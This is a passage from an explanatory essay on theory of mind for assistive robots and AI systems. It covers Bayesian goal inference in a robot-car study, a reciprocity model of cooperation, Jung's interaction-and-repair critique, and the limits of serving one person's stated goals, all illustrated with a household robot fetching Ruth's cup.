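|---|---|---|
| The whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
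| The maximum-likelihood goal | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A goal drawn at random from the prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

When the other car arrived first, maximum likelihood was hardly better than making no inference. The largest gap in the table is therefore between maximum likelihood and the Bayesian methods. Planning with the whole posterior was also safer than planning with its most probable goal, but the evidence for this is weaker. The percentages are consistent with 129 trials in the first column and 580 in the second, so the difference is one collision in the first and about eight in the second.

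Planning with the whole posterior is safer for the same reason that the robot asks Ruth about her cup. A planner that uses only the most probable goal treats a probability of 0.55 the same as one of 0.99, while one that uses the whole posterior also accounts for what happens if a less probable goal is the true one. This makes it more cautious, and when the other car went straight on, the robot car was slightly more efficient if it used only the most probable goal.

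Jain and colleagues also gave the network pictures of the other car. In one test, every blue car turned left and every red car went straight, so the picture worked like a turn signal. When the other car arrived first, this reduced the collision rate from 1.57% to zero. But the robot car infers the other driver's goal only to reach its own destination without a crash. It tries to minimize its distance from that destination, its effort and the risk of collision, but not the other driver's discomfort at having to brake hard to avoid it.

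### Helping those who would help back

An assistant that serves anyone's goals will also serve the goals of people who exploit it. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bayesian Reciprocator, a model that values another agent's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other agent cooperates in the same way. In Ullman and colleagues' terms, the weight ρ that it gives the other agent depends on the ρ that it infers the other agent has.

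In a simplified version, an agent loses 1 point by helping and its partner gains 3, and the agent believes with probability *b* that the partner is also a reciprocator. The agent helps when 3*b* is greater than 1, or when *b* is above one third. Assume that reciprocators help 95% of the time, because they sometimes slip, and that selfish agents help 5% of the time. If the agent starts with even odds and the partner helps twice, the odds are 361 to 1 that the partner is a reciprocator. If the partner then fails to help once, the odds fall to 19 to 1. This still leaves *b* at 0.95, so the agent keeps helping.

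The best-known strategy for repeated games, tit-for-tat, copies the other player's last move. It would respond to the slip by refusing to cooperate, and two players using it could keep punishing each other for a single mistake. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe such strategies as inflexible automata that lack a theory of mind. The Reciprocator reasons about payoffs rather than particular moves, so it can also cooperate in games it has not played before.

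Agents can sometimes cooperate without this much reasoning. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations in which cooperative groups outcompeted selfish ones when individuals merely adjusted their behaviour to each partner. A theory of mind is therefore more likely to help when the games keep changing or mistakes are common than in one simple game played repeatedly.

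Unlike the Reciprocator, the golden rule applies however the other person has behaved. The Reciprocator's condition protects the agent from a thief, but it works against people who cannot show concern for others. If Ruth can no longer move or speak, b stays at its prior, so how much her needs count depends on what the Reciprocator assumes about strangers.

### Goals that form between people

CLIPS, the cooking robot and the robot car are all built on the assumption that the person already has a goal and that their behaviour reveals it. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that this view depends on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that meaning starts in hidden mental states and is then expressed in behaviour, the second is that understanding people means inferring those states, and the third is that an observer can do this just by watching. In the false-belief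 test, for example, the child watches Sally but never talks to her.

Jung draws on sociologists who study conversation in detail and argue that people produce the meaning of an action together, through how they respond to it. Suppose someone in a hallway raises a hand and moves it from side to side. If the other person waves back, it was a greeting. If the other person looks over their shoulder to see whom it was for, the two have a small misunderstanding to sort out. On its own, the gesture has what Jung calls "meaning potential". A robot should therefore treat each of its actions as a hypothesis about what is going on, watch how people respond, and repair the interaction if the response is unexpected.

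This objection applies to the cup example. Ruth may have walked into the kitchen without deciding on a drink, and said "Oh, go on then" when the robot held up the mug. In that case, it was neither true nor false beforehand that she wanted coffee, so the robot's 0.881 for the teacup was not the probability of any fact about her. The cooking robot would have the same problem with someone who chose between salad and stew only after seeing what was on the table, because Ghose and colleagues assume that people choose a meal at the start and keep to it.

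But the two approaches differ less than they seem to when a system can ask, probe and repair. A robot that asks Ruth which cup she wants does not assume it can learn everything it needs from her behaviour. The cooking robot acts partly to see how the person responds, which is close to what Jung recommends. One of Jung's own examples, a self-driving car described by Sadigh and colleagues in 2016, has also been interpreted both ways. Jung credits the car with modelling the dynamics of traffic instead of internal states, while Ghose and colleagues cite the same work as an example of steering people with an explicit model of their rewards.

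Repair can also enter the calculation. Suppose the robot watches Ruth's face as it hands over the teacup, and changes it for the mug if she frowns. If this reduces the cost of a wrong cup from 3 to 0.5, handing over the teacup at a probability of 0.881 is worth

0.881 − 0.119 × 0.5 = 0.82

which is slightly more than the 0.8 for asking. So a robot that can correct its mistakes can ask fewer questions. It still needs the probability, because offering the less likely cup first would mean far more corrections.

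Jung says that he does not want to dismiss theory of mind, but he expects robots that depend on it to reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle. He wants designers to train robots to keep an interaction going and repair it. His paper is an argument without a robot or an experiment, so it is still unclear how much better such robots would do. The approach also requires someone who can respond to the robot. Ruth could not respond when she was on the phone next door and the robot was about to clear away her tea, so it had to rely on a model of her or leave the cup alone.

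### What serving one goal leaves out

An assistant that always identifies the goal correctly can still harm a bystander. Suppose Ruth asks a robot for the last clean mug, which her neighbour David left to be collected that afternoon. The probability that she wants it and the value of handing it over are both close to 1, but the calculation leaves out David's loss. A robot with a model of David could include his loss, but it would then have to decide how to weigh it against Ruth's gain. Potapov and Rodionov leave that question open at the end of their paper, along with what should count as an agent. Kampik and colleagues offer an answer for agents whose scores are known, but their two ways of combining scores lead to different choices of concert for the friends.

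People can also have mistaken goals, but Ghose and colleagues assume that the person makes no mistakes. A robot that models beliefs can handle a mistake about where something is, as Leonardo did with the swapped snacks. But suppose Ruth asks for her evening tablets because she has forgotten that she already took them. Her goal is clear, and she will confirm it if the robot asks. Telling her that she has already had the tablets would help her, and anyone who imagines being in her place, and as forgetful as she is, would want to be told. An assistant that measures its success by whether she gets what she asked for has no reason to tell her.

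Other interests never show in anyone's behaviour or requests. The system by Jain and colleagues remained uncertain about one such want in a second test, where a car was stuck behind a slower one on a single-lane road and its movements could not show how fast its driver wanted to go. The system's posterior stayed wide and close to the prior instead of settling on the car's actual speed. A household robot with a posterior like that could detect that it had something to ask Ruth about. But this works only for wants that the designers have put into the model, such as a preferred speed. The cooking robot has a list of 30 meals and CLIPS has a set of possible goals, and neither includes how the person feels about the dishes.

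So the robot can ask Ruth what she would like, hear "tea", and bring it in her mother's cup, as she hoped. When she has finished, she has no further goal for the robot to serve, and it puts the cup in the dishwasher.
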